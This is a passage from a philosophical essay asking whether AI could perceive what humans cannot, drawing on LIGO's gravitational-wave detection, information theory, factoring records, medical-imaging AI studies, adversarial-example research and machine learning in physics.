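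One such answer is that the vat story explains people's experience less well than real hands do. Dustin Locke replied that this answer doesn't carry over to Lewis's swapped worlds, because choosing the better of two explanations requires finding some feature on which they differ, and the swapped worlds have no such feature. Locke seems right, since a vat world needs extra machinery, while a swapped world is exactly as simple as the original.

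Other answers apply better here. Some philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't rule out every alternative. By that standard, a physicist who measures an electron's charge knows which property it has. Lewis could still say that no test distinguishes the swapped worlds, and Schaffer's objection doesn't offer one.

The AI is in the same position as the physicist on either view. If a good measurement is enough for knowledge, people already have that knowledge. If it isn't, the AI lacks it too, because a swap would change nothing in its sensors or memory.

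Lewis mentioned one possible exception, which Majeed (2020) examines in *Ramseyan humility*. Suppose that all fundamental properties are qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and that experiencing one is enough to know which property it is. Then conscious beings would know some intrinsic natures directly. An AI without experiences would know none, but a conscious AI might know properties that no human experiences.

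That is one of the few ways N4 could be true of physical properties without anyone crossing a horizon. It requires qualia to be the basic stuff of electrons, experience to reveal what those qualia are, and the AI to be conscious. All three are highly controversial. Even then, the AI's knowledge would come from its own experience, not from better sensors, and people might know things through their own experience that the AI did not.

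### The Eleatic principle

One way to defend the strong version is to deny that hidden, inert properties exist. In Plato's *Sophist*, a visitor from Elea suggests that to be real is to have some power to affect something else or to be affected, however slightly. Philosophers call this the Eleatic principle. It would make the strong version nearly true by definition, because a thing with no causal links at all wouldn't be real.

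The best reason not to believe in properties that do nothing is that people have found out about neutrinos, infrared and everything else in physics through their effects. Someone who believes in one property that does nothing has no better evidence for it than for a million others. Philosophers who think that all basic properties are powers reason in a similar way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they often agree with Lewis that people couldn't know the kind of intrinsic natures he describes, and conclude that nobody should believe in them.

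There are several reasons to doubt the principle. Many philosophers and mathematicians think numbers exist, even though numbers don't cause anything. Lewis also questioned the step from "nobody could know this" to "this isn't there", asking who had ever promised him that he could know everything. David Armstrong worried that if charge is only a power to move other things, and those things are also only powers, it becomes hard to say what any of the powers belong to. James Ladyman and Don Ross, however, are willing to accept a world of relations without underlying individual objects, and argue that quantum physics already suggests one.

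The principle works better as advice about what to believe than as a claim about what exists. Not believing in a particular inert property is sensible, but that doesn't show that no inert properties exist. Their possible existence does little to help a defender of N4, though, because by C1 an AI couldn't register them either.

Even if the Eleatic principle is true, it removes only some of the hard cases. It rules out Lewis's idlers and the inert natures that Langton finds in Kant, but not the properties that Lewis thought were responsible for how electrons behave, because those have effects. Which property has which effects still makes no observable difference. A philosopher who wants to eliminate that question has to add that a property is nothing more than its powers.

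Horizons remain a problem under any theory of properties. The principle requires real things to be able to affect something, while the strong version requires them to affect something people can observe. A star that explodes today 20 billion light-years away meets the first requirement because it heats the planets around it, but no person or AI on Earth will ever detect the explosion.

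## Turning a signal into something people can perceive

No signal from a star beyond the cosmic event horizon reaches Earth, so instruments have nothing to translate. When a signal does arrive, people still need a way to observe it. C3 is the premise that people can amplify the change a signal causes until they observe it. This looks simple for a Geiger counter, which turns each particle into a click, but most instruments need more steps, and any step could lose or distort part of the signal.

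### From a gravitational wave to a sound

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles, then does the reverse. LIGO first recorded one on September 14, 2015, at its detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Nobody felt the wave, although it passed through everyone on Earth.

Each detector has two arms at right angles, with a mirror at each end of each arm. The wave changes the difference between the arms' lengths by

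ΔL = hL

where L is the length of an arm, 4 kilometers, and h is the strain, the fraction by which the wave changes distances. Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, report a peak strain of 10⁻²¹. The change was therefore 4×10⁻¹⁸ meters, about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

To measure this, LIGO splits a beam of infrared laser light between the arms. When the two beams meet again, the crests of one fall almost exactly on the troughs of the other, so very little light comes out. If the arms change length, the crests shift and the amount of light changes. The mirrors send the light back and forth along each arm, which multiplies the effect by about 300. They also build up the laser's 20 watts to 100 kilowatts in each arm. Photons arrive at random, so a brighter beam gives a steadier count.

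Light sensors turn the outgoing light into an electrical signal, which electronics convert into 16,384 numbers a second. These numbers capture only part of the wave's effect, because a control system pushes on a mirror to keep the arms in tune, and this cancels some of the change the detector is meant to measure. *Calibration of the Advanced LIGO detectors* (2016) explains how the team recovers the full change by adding the cancelled part to the part that remained.

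A graph of the recovered strain shows mostly noise. The ground shakes at low frequencies, the power grid hums at 60 Hz, and the fibers that hold the mirrors vibrate like guitar strings. For the published plot, the team removed everything outside 35 to 350 Hz, along with the known hums inside that range. This left a wave of about eight cycles in a fifth of a second. It grew stronger as its frequency rose from 35 to 150 Hz, then quickly died away.

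People can hear those frequencies, so a loudspeaker can play the strain directly, as a low thump. LIGO also released a version at a higher pitch, because human ears are poor at hearing very deep notes. The higher pitch makes the rising sweep, which was already in the data, easier to hear, and it sounds like a chirp.

A person can get a surprising amount from the plot alone. *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016) measures the time between the points where the wave crosses zero, which gives its frequency at each moment. Two objects in orbit lose energy to gravitational waves, so they spiral inward and circle faster. If the wave has frequency f, the time left before they merge is roughly

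t = 5 (GM/c³)^(−5/3) (8πf)^(−8/3)

where G is the gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and M is the chirp mass, a particular combination of the two objects' masses. With a chirp mass of 30 Suns, the climb from 35 to 150 Hz takes about 0.17 seconds, close to what the plot shows. Two typical neutron stars would take about 35 seconds.

If the two objects were equal, each had a mass of about 35 Suns, and they were about 350 kilometers apart when the wave peaked. Ordinary stars are far too big to get that close without colliding. Neutron stars are small enough, but they collapse if they're heavier than about three Suns, so that leaves black holes. People can check this reasoning by hand, even though they can't sense gravitational waves.

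### Choosing colors for infrared

Turning infrared data into a picture involves more choices. Suppose an astronomer uses the James Webb Space Telescope to take three exposures of a nebula, a cloud of gas and dust, through filters that pass light near 900, 2,000 and 4,400 nanometers. Each exposure is a grid of brightness values with no color. She displays the first in blue, the second in green and the third in red, then combines them. A star that is bright only at 4,400 nanometers appears red.

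A telescope measures a star's position and its brightness through each filter, but the colors in the image are a convention. They usually follow the order of the rainbow, with blue for the shortest wavelength and red for the longest. An astronomer could swap red and blue, and anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it.

She also has to choose a brightness scale. Parts of a nebula can be thousands of times brighter than others, a wider range than a screen can show, so image makers brighten the faint parts much more than the bright ones. They also decide which values to show as pure black. Nobody can recover those values from the picture, because they all look the same.

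The choice of colors affects what people think they see. *Image-Processing Techniques for the Creation of Presentation-Quality Astronomical Images* credits the Hubble Space Telescope's picture of the nebula M16 with showing how colors can suggest depth, motion and texture. The image makers used green for light from hydrogen and red for light from sulfur, so viewers can distinguish the two. Both kinds of light are actually deep red, at about 656 and 673 nanometers, and a person close to the nebula would have trouble telling them apart.

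*The Aesthetics of Astrophysics* (Rector, 2017) notes that the public can interpret such images differently from astronomers. Someone who thinks M16 is really green has misunderstood the convention, but could still use the picture to find the hydrogen.

### The data-processing inequality

Filtering, recoloring and brightening all start with a record and produce a display. Call the thing in the world X, the record S and the display Y. If software makes Y from S alone, then

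I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;S)

By the data-processing inequality, translating a signal Y can lose information about X but can never add any. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures this information as the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be at any of four brightness levels. Someone who doesn't know the level has two bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions would settle it. A sensor that records the exact level removes both bits. If a screen displays the sensor's reading only as "bright" for the top two levels and "dim" for the other two, the viewer gets one bit, and no processing of the screen image can recover the other.

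A person who has S can make Y herself, so she learns nothing more about X if she is also given Y. A person who has only Y can't know more about X than a person who has both, so she can't know more than a person who has only S.

Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face adds eyelashes that nobody can see in the original. It learned about eyelashes from other photographs, so its picture doesn't come from S alone and doesn't break the rule. Those photographs are evidence of what faces usually look like, but they can't show that this particular person has lost her eyelashes.

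The same bound applies to an AI that reads S. Its answer comes from S and any data it already had, so it can't contain more information about X than those records do, however intelligent the AI is. The AI may still find information that people overlook, because the inequality limits the amount of information, not how easy it is to extract.

A translation loses no information if someone could reverse it. A computer can print every number in a digital record, and a person could type them all back in. So once a machine has stored a signal as numbers, C3 holds in full, at least in principle.

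### A million pixels at ten bits a second

Some cameras on aircraft and satellites separate the light from each point on the ground into about 200 narrow bands. If the camera stores each band as a 12-bit number, one pixel holds about 2,400 bits. A color on an ordinary screen holds 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue. About a hundred successive colors can therefore show everything the camera recorded at that point, and about a hundred successive images can do the same for the whole scene. At one image a second, this takes less than two minutes.

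However, a viewer could take in little of what went past. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* describes experiments in which people identified one stimulus at a time from a known set. Averaged over many studies, they managed about 2.5 bits, enough to identify about six levels. A viewer who sees a gray patch on its own can't say which of 4,096 levels it represents. Displaying the number instead solves that problem, but the viewer then has to read 200 numbers for every pixel.

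Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people take in and act on information at only about 10 bits per second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The typist slows down sharply when copying random letters.

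Their other examples don't depend on finger speed. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's Cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 4.3×10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, while the record for memorizing binary digits is about 5 bits per second. Reading and recognizing objects have the highest rates, up to about 50 bits per second.

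At 10 bits per second, a person would need 4 minutes to take in one uncompressed pixel from the 200-band camera. A picture of a million pixels would take more than 7 years without a break. Compression would help because neighboring bands often have similar values, but it would have to shrink the data by a factor of about 8,300 for a person to take in the picture in eight hours.

The bottleneck is in the brain, which loses almost all of the information the eyes send it, for reasons nobody has fully explained. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light receptors in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. A hundred images of a million pixels each, shown at one per second, come to 24 million bits per second. This is within the nerve's capacity, though the eye sees fine detail only near the center of its gaze.

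*Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* traces the idea that people have a roughly constant information rate to 1952, when the psychologist W. E. Hick measured how quickly people chose between different numbers of options. Going from two options to four added about as much time as going from four to eight. Each doubling adds one bit, so people seemed to need a fixed time per bit.

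Critics object mainly to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a much higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calculates that describing a person's basic posture alone takes about 465 bits per second. He works for Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in a higher figure.

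*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why such numbers can differ so much. Zheng and Meister count only choices that change the result of a task. A typist's choice of key counts, but how hard she presses it doesn't. Jiang adds that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that no one has yet measured. But Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit that neural engineering may never get around.

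Better displays might help too. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, claims that a well-designed diagram conveys far more bits per second than the same content in prose. It also acknowledges that the upper limit of human visual processing is poorly understood. A good diagram does present more bits at once, but Zheng and Meister ask how many of them a person can use.

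For the camera, the exact rate doesn't matter much. Even at Angle's 465 bits per second, a person would need two months of continuous attention to take in the million-pixel picture. The translation would leave nothing out, but it would be too slow to use. The advantage of an AI that can work with all 200 bands at once is therefore speed, since people could look up any number in the data that they wanted to check.

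Scientists look at very little of the data they record. LIGO stores about 100,000 channels of data on the state of each detector, but its best-known plot shows a fraction of a second from one filtered channel at each site. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and if an AI decides, people see only what it selected unless they go back to the full record.

### Signals stored as quantum states

So far, S has been a list of numbers, which people can copy and print. The hardest case for C3 would be a device that instead stored a signal as a quantum state, which nobody can copy or read out in full.

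The simplest quantum object is a qubit, such as the spin of an electron. An experimenter can measure the spin along a horizontal or vertical axis, but measuring it along one destroys the information about the other. In a conventional experiment, the experimenter measures each sample as it arrives and has to choose what to measure each time. A device with a quantum memory can store the samples unmeasured and process several together.

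Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (2021) that for some tasks this saves an enormous number of samples, even if the device processes only two at a time. Write X for the horizontal measurement here and Z for the vertical one. They interfere with each other because their order matters, and in the mathematics, XZ = −ZX. With two copies of the qubit, the device can measure a joint property of the pair, written X⊗X or Z⊗Z. Then

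(X⊗X)(Z⊗Z) = (XZ)⊗(XZ) = (−ZX)⊗(−ZX) = (Z⊗Z)(X⊗X)

The two minus signs cancel, so the order no longer matters and the device can measure both properties on the same pair. Over many pairs, this gives the size of the average result for X and for Z, but finding whether each average is positive or negative takes a further step.

A conventional experiment can need a number of samples that grows like 2ⁿ to learn all the averages of this kind for a system of n qubits, while the paired method needs a number roughly proportional to n. For 50 qubits, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. At a thousand samples a second, the conventional experiment would take about 36,000 years.

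Huang and colleagues also ran experiments on a quantum processor with up to 40 qubits, and found a substantial advantage even though the processor made errors. *Foundations for learning from noisy quantum experiments* (2022) proved that a noisy quantum device can outperform even a perfect conventional experiment. *Exponential quantum advantage for learning signals with a single qubit* (2026) gives a method for proving an advantage over every possible sequence of conventional experiments, including those that use early results to choose later measurements.

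Two observers could receive identical samples, and the one with a quantum memory could learn in minutes what the other could not learn in thousands of years. This is the closest known physics comes to the situation required by N4, the claim that what an AI registers would stay inaccessible to humans.

But the device's last step is a measurement that produces an ordinary number, which people can print. An AI on ordinary chips would read the same number. People can also own these devices, and they have built all of them so far. The advantage comes from the quantum memory, not from being an AI.

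No display of a quantum signal can completely replace the stored state. In 1973 the mathematician Alexander Holevo proved that n qubits can never yield more than n bits about a message stored in them. Reading out the qubits also uses them up. If the device measures its samples to answer one question, the printout may be useless for answering another that the unmeasured samples could have answered.

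C3 holds in a weaker form. People can observe the answer to any question the device can answer, but they can't get every answer from the same samples. An AI running on a quantum computer couldn't either, because Holevo's limit would apply to whatever it read from its own memory.

### Checking a translation

A translation can keep all the information and still mislead people. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high loses no information, since anyone who knows about the error can subtract it, but someone has to discover it first.

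The easiest way to check an instrument is to compare it with the senses where both work. In August 1609 Galileo took Venetian senators up a bell tower and showed them ships through his telescope, two hours or more before anyone could see them without it. When the ships arrived, the senators could confirm what the telescope had shown. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that this kind of overlap first justifies trust in an instrument, and that people can then extend that trust to things they can't see unaided.

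That extension can fail. In 1610 Martin Horky, who had tried Galileo's telescope in Bologna, complained that it worked wonderfully on Earth but was deceptive when pointed at the sky. His objection was reasonable, because success with ships didn't prove that the telescope worked for stars. Galileo helped to answer it by working out how long each of Jupiter's moons took to orbit the planet, which let other people check his predictions of where the moons would appear on later nights.

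People can't sense the gravitational waves that LIGO measures, so its team tests the detector with known disturbances. They push a mirror slightly by shining a separate laser on it. They then compare the detector's reading with the movement they calculate from the laser's power. For the 2015 signal, this method put the uncertainty in the size of the strain at less than 10%. The team cross-checked the calibration with two other methods, one based on the main laser's wavelength and the other on a radio-frequency oscillator.

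Hacking's grids, which a machine makes in a known shape too small to see, test a microscope in much the same way. LIGO's team can also use the calibration laser to imitate an entire gravitational wave. In September 2010, a few members of the team secretly added a false signal to an earlier version of the detectors. Their colleagues found it, analyzed it and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was a test.

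Independent instruments help to rule out local faults. The 2015 wave reached Livingston about 7 milliseconds before Hanford. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel between the two sites, so a wave moving at the speed of light could have produced that delay. Abbott and colleagues also checked the seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers at each site. No disturbance recorded by these sensors could account for more than 6% of the signal.

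Noise at the two sites might still have matched by chance. The team couldn't shield the detectors from gravitational waves to measure the noise alone, so they shifted the data from one detector by more than 10 milliseconds. Any match after the shift had to be a coincidence. Repeating this with many different shifts turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of more than 200,000 years, and the team found no coincidence as strong as the real signal. *GW150914* (2016) reports that two independent analyses found the same event by comparing the data with waves predicted by general relativity.

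A stronger test came in August 2017, when LIGO recorded a much longer chirp, the kind expected from two neutron stars. Unlike black holes, colliding neutron stars should also give off light. A satellite detected a burst of gamma rays about 1.7 seconds after the merger. That night, astronomers searched the part of the sky indicated by the gravitational-wave detectors and found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light-years away.

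People could test an AI's translation in the same ways. If an AI reported a faint signal that nobody else could find in a sensor's data, engineers could secretly add known signals to the data and check whether the AI reported them correctly. They could also ask it to predict what a different kind of instrument would record.

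## Patterns in data that machines find and people miss

An AI that reports a signal nobody else can find might be faulty, or it might be finding something in the same data that people miss. The second possibility is the version of the narrow-band argument with the most evidence, because researchers can show a machine and a person the same picture and score both. Wang says AI detects subtle features in medical images that humans can't perceive, and he is right about some kinds of image.

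The claim is compatible with the causal-connection argument. A photograph in a hospital's files was taken with an instrument that people already own, so the only question is who can interpret it.

### Usable information

Mutual information can't express this difference, because it doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they're no help to anyone who can't.

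Their definition brings in the observer. Let X be what the observer wants to know, S the data, and V the set of prediction methods she is able to use. Each method f assigns a probability to every possible value of X. Its surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value, so a method that gave the truth a probability of one half is surprised by one bit. Then

H_V(X|S) = the lowest average surprise that any f in V achieves when it sees S

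and H_V(X) is the lowest average surprise without the data. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(S→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|S)

Usable information is the number of bits by which the data reduce the observer's surprise when she uses the best method available to her. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose the task is to predict a patient's sex from a medical image, and half the patients are men. Without the image, the best prediction averages one bit of surprise. A doctor who sees no difference between men's and women's images still averages one bit with it, so the image contains no usable information for her. A program that is right 90% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 90%, averages 0.47 bits, so the same image contains 0.53 bits of usable information for anyone who has the program.

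Xu and colleagues say that computation can increase usable information, which they describe as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that there is no violation, since processing only makes existing information more usable. They agree about what happens. For example, decrypting a message about secret plans leaves its mutual information with those plans unchanged, but raises the usable information for a reader who couldn't break the code.

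### The factors of a large number

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, reveals on the 24th try that it equals 89 × 97. The number alone determines these factors, but finding them takes some work.

With larger numbers, the work of factoring grows until nobody can do it, and RSA encryption relies on this. A standard RSA-2048 key contains a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes, each about 1,024 bits long. There are roughly 2¹⁰¹³ primes of that length, so identifying the smaller factor takes about a thousand bits of information. The 617-digit number contains all of that information, but people can use almost none of it with current methods and computers.

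Computer scientists test the limits of factoring on a list of challenge numbers. In 2020 a French and American team factored an 829-bit number, a job that would have taken a single processor core 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that this used about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, spread over many chips for two weeks, at an estimated cost of $414,000. AI coding agents helped speed up the software, but the mathematical method was already well known.

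The current factoring record is probably 896 bits. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) says Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored a challenge number of that size the same month, with help from the company's AI model Claude and up to 2,048 chips. CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* also mentions the result, but both reports are secondhand.

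Either way, breaking a 2,048-bit key is far off. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that it would take about 10¹⁰ times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's rate, a million graphics chips would need more than 100,000 years.

Nobody has proved that a much faster method of breaking RSA encryption is impossible, so an AI might find one. Rumors that this had happened spread in November 2026, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they were false. Anthropic had published an attack, found by a research version of Claude, on a different kind of encryption based on geometric structures called lattices. The attack needs a quantum computer, which would have to be larger than the Earth, according to the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*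 (2026).

That episode suggests what a real break would look like. Independent cryptographers were able to review the lattice attack before publication because they could read and run the method. A fast factoring method would enlarge V for everyone who learned it, so the AI would keep its advantage only while the method stayed secret. Even without knowing the method, people could check the AI's results. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, confirming Lu's answer takes one division.

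### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Until a few years ago, nobody thought these photographs showed the patient's sex.

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported training a neural network on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, along with each patient's age, sex and other details. They tested it on photographs from 12,026 other people in one dataset and 999 in another. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, the network gave the man's the higher score for "male" about 97% of the time. It estimated age to within about 3.3 years on average. Maps of the areas that most influenced its answers about sex highlighted the blood vessels, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula, which handles detailed vision. The maps didn't show how those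 areas differed between men and women.

The comparison with doctors is a little unfair. Doctors know a patient's sex from the chart, so they have no reason to practice reading it from the retina, while the network was trained on hundreds of thousands of labeled examples.

In 2021 Edward Korot and colleagues trained a network to predict a person's sex from retinal photographs, using a British collection of about 85,000. It was right 86.5% of the time on other photographs from that collection and 78.6% of the time on 252 from a London eye hospital. In the hospital set, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the center of the macula. The lower accuracy on diseased eyes suggests that the network used the shape of the fovea rather than a signal from the camera.

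In 2023 Parsa Delavari and colleagues in Canada used a network's maps to come up with 14 ways in which men's and women's retinas might differ, then measured them in new photographs. They found nine of these differences, and five of those appeared again in a third set of photographs. For example, men's eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc.

The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, whose accuracy rose from 50.4%, about chance, to 67.6%. The usable information they got from each photograph rose from zero to about 0.09 bits, well short of what a good network gets. Either networks use more than these five differences, or people can't judge the differences accurately by eye. A computer can measure the length of the vessels, though, and print it next to the picture.

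### Recorded race from an X-ray

The X-ray case is less settled. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images in which radiologists see no sign of it. The networks scored between 91% and 99% on X-rays across several datasets, on the same kind of measure that gave Poplin's network 97%. They scored lower on mammograms, at 81%.

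The researchers tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index predicted it with a score of only 55%, and the pattern of diseases with 61%, where 50% is chance. The networks still worked when the researchers covered parts of the images. The researchers also filtered the images until a person could no longer tell they were X-rays, and the networks still did much better than chance. The signal did not seem to be confined to any one part of the body or level of detail.

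Race is a social category that patients report, so the networks must have inferred it from physical differences in the images that correlate with it. Some of those differences have nothing to do with patients' bodies. In 2024 William Lotter showed, with two large collections of chest X-rays, that the way staff take and process an image affects a network's prediction of race. Changing an image's contrast settings or crop shifted the prediction, and these settings differed between racial groups in the original data. His results explain only part of the signal.

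In a 2025 study, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues at the University of Washington found that a model trained to find disease in chest X-rays, with no instruction to look for race, still encoded a lot of information about the patient's race, sex and age in its internal representation of each image. The model also missed disease in some groups, including Black women, more often than radiologists did. Nobody has yet published a list of racial differences in X-rays that radiologists can learn, as Delavari's team did for the retina, so race in X-rays remains the better example of a signal that machines use and people can't yet describe.

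### Signals from the scanner

A network can also succeed by recognizing something irrelevant. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals. A network could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at another hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave a score of 86% on the pooled X-rays.

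Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth made the same point in 2024 with a deliberately implausible question. They trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The networks scored 63% for beans and 73% for beer. Knee X-rays don't show what people eat or drink, so the networks were presumably picking up differences between clinics, equipment and patients.

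Measuring usable information doesn't show whether a pattern comes from the thing being studied or from how the data were collected. If a clinic photographed all its men with one camera and all its women with another, the photographs would contain a full bit of usable information about sex even if men's and women's retinas were identical, because the cameras would differ.

The trouble appears when the network moves. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure that scores one image at a time and can be negative, which means that the model would have done better to ignore the image. The program that is right 90% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 90%, scores +0.85 bits when it's right and −2.32 bits when it's wrong. Suppose half its success came from a quirk of one camera, and at a new hospital it is right only 60% of the time but just as confident.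 Its average is now

0.6 × 0.85 − 0.4 × 2.32 ≈ −0.42 bits

so the new hospital would be better off tossing a coin and admitting it.

This is why tests at other hospitals matter. They aren't conclusive, because two hospitals can share a quirk and a real signal can weaken when the patients differ. The best evidence is a difference that someone can measure without the network. By that standard, the retinal signal is well supported, but the signal for race in X-rays is a mixture that nobody has fully separated.

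### Features in ordinary photographs

Machines may also use patterns in everyday pictures that people can't see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but the classifier labels it a cat. Many researchers took this as a sign that classifiers are badly flawed.

In the 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that the classifier is often responding to real patterns in the images. They held that ordinary photographs of cats contain faint patterns that reliably go with cats, and that the altered dog picture contains those patterns too.

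A pattern could be reliable yet invisible to people. A small color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose two kinds of picture differ in each number by an average of a twentieth of a standard deviation, and each number varies independently. A person looking at the picture would see only a little graininess, and a guess based on one number would be right about 51% of the time. A program that adds up the evidence from all 3,072 numbers would be right about 92% of the time, because the two kinds would then be 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.8 standard deviations apart.

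Ilyas and colleagues altered thousands of pictures so that a classifier got them wrong, then relabeled each one with the classifier's wrong answer. A dog altered to register as a cat was now labeled "cat", so to a person the whole collection looked mislabeled. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. The network can't have learned much about cats from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the faint patterns.

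In a harder version, the team altered the pictures in every category and gave them the label of the next category on the list, so all the dogs were labeled "frog". Anyone who learned from the visible content of these pictures would call every real dog a frog. The network still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly.

Critics accepted the experiment but questioned how broadly its findings apply. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contained no useful pattern, and a network trained on them learned nothing about real pictures, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Gabriel Goh found that visible features had leaked into the first version of the experiment, though not into the harder one. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the faint patterns were much less useful to networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. They concluded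 that the patterns are closer to shortcuts for one style of training than to real features of cats.

These patterns aren't completely invisible to people. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, mostly at Google, showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither picture was of a cat, but people chose the one altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 256. The effect was small, but it suggests that people can perceive some patterns they can't point to.

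Who is right about cats hardly matters for N4, the premise that what an AI registers would stay inaccessible to humans. The patterns are differences in pixel values, so a person can subtract the original picture from the altered one, multiply the difference by 50 and look at the result. It usually looks like colored static, which people can see but can't recognize as anything to do with cats.

### Machine learning in physics

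In physics, a machine might discover a phenomenon nobody knew about, a better description of a known one, or a design for a new instrument. So far, most of the well-documented successes have been better descriptions and instrument designs.

In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University gave a program only videos of moving objects and asked how many numbers it takes to describe each one. A neural network learned to compress video frames into a short list of numbers and predict the next frames from it. A second step estimated how many of the numbers were needed. One video showed a double pendulum, a rod swinging from the end of another rod. Physicists describe it with four quantities: the angle and rotation speed of each rod. The program's estimate was 4.7.

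When the team restricted the network to four numbers, two of them roughly matched the angles of the rods, and the researchers did not recognize the other two. The program also estimated that describing a flame in a fireplace takes about 24 numbers, but there is no standard answer to check that estimate against.

In 2025, Wentao Yu and colleagues at Emory University reported results that are easier to interpret, from an experiment on dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with tiny solid grains floating in it. The grains push on one another through the gas, which makes the forces lopsided, so one grain can attract another that repels it. The team filmed the grains in three dimensions and trained a network to work out the forces from their movements. They built in known facts, such as that the grains differ in size and that gravity and drag act on each one.

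The network accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the forces, which was enough to show that two common assumptions were off. Theorists usually take a grain's charge to be proportional to its radius, but the measured charge followed a different rule that depended on conditions in the gas. They also assume that the force between two grains fades as

e^(−r/λ)

where r is the distance between them and λ, the screening length, depends only on the gas. The team found that λ also depends on the size of the grains. As a check, they calculated the mass of each grain from the network's results in two independent ways, and the answers agreed.

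Machines have also found things in archived data. In 2025 Xing Tan and colleagues ran a neural network over recordings from seismometers at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples. Standard methods had found about 12,000 earthquakes there since 2022, and the network found more than 54,000 in the same period. Plotted on a map, the extra earthquakes showed faults much more sharply, including a ring around the area where the ground is rising. David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez of the European Space Agency used a network to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope for anything odd, which took two and a half days. They then checked the top candidates themselves and confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects, over 800 of which had never appeared in the scientific literature. Most were colliding galaxies and other known types, though a few dozen fitted no category.

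In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Their program starts from a large grid of possible lasers, mirrors and other parts, and adjusts all the settings together to make the simulated detector more sensitive. For some kinds of signal, the best design would detect sources up to about 3.7 times as far away as the best human design could, covering up to 50 times the volume of space. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine about a strange early design that sent light around an extra ring three kilometers long. It used an idea for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

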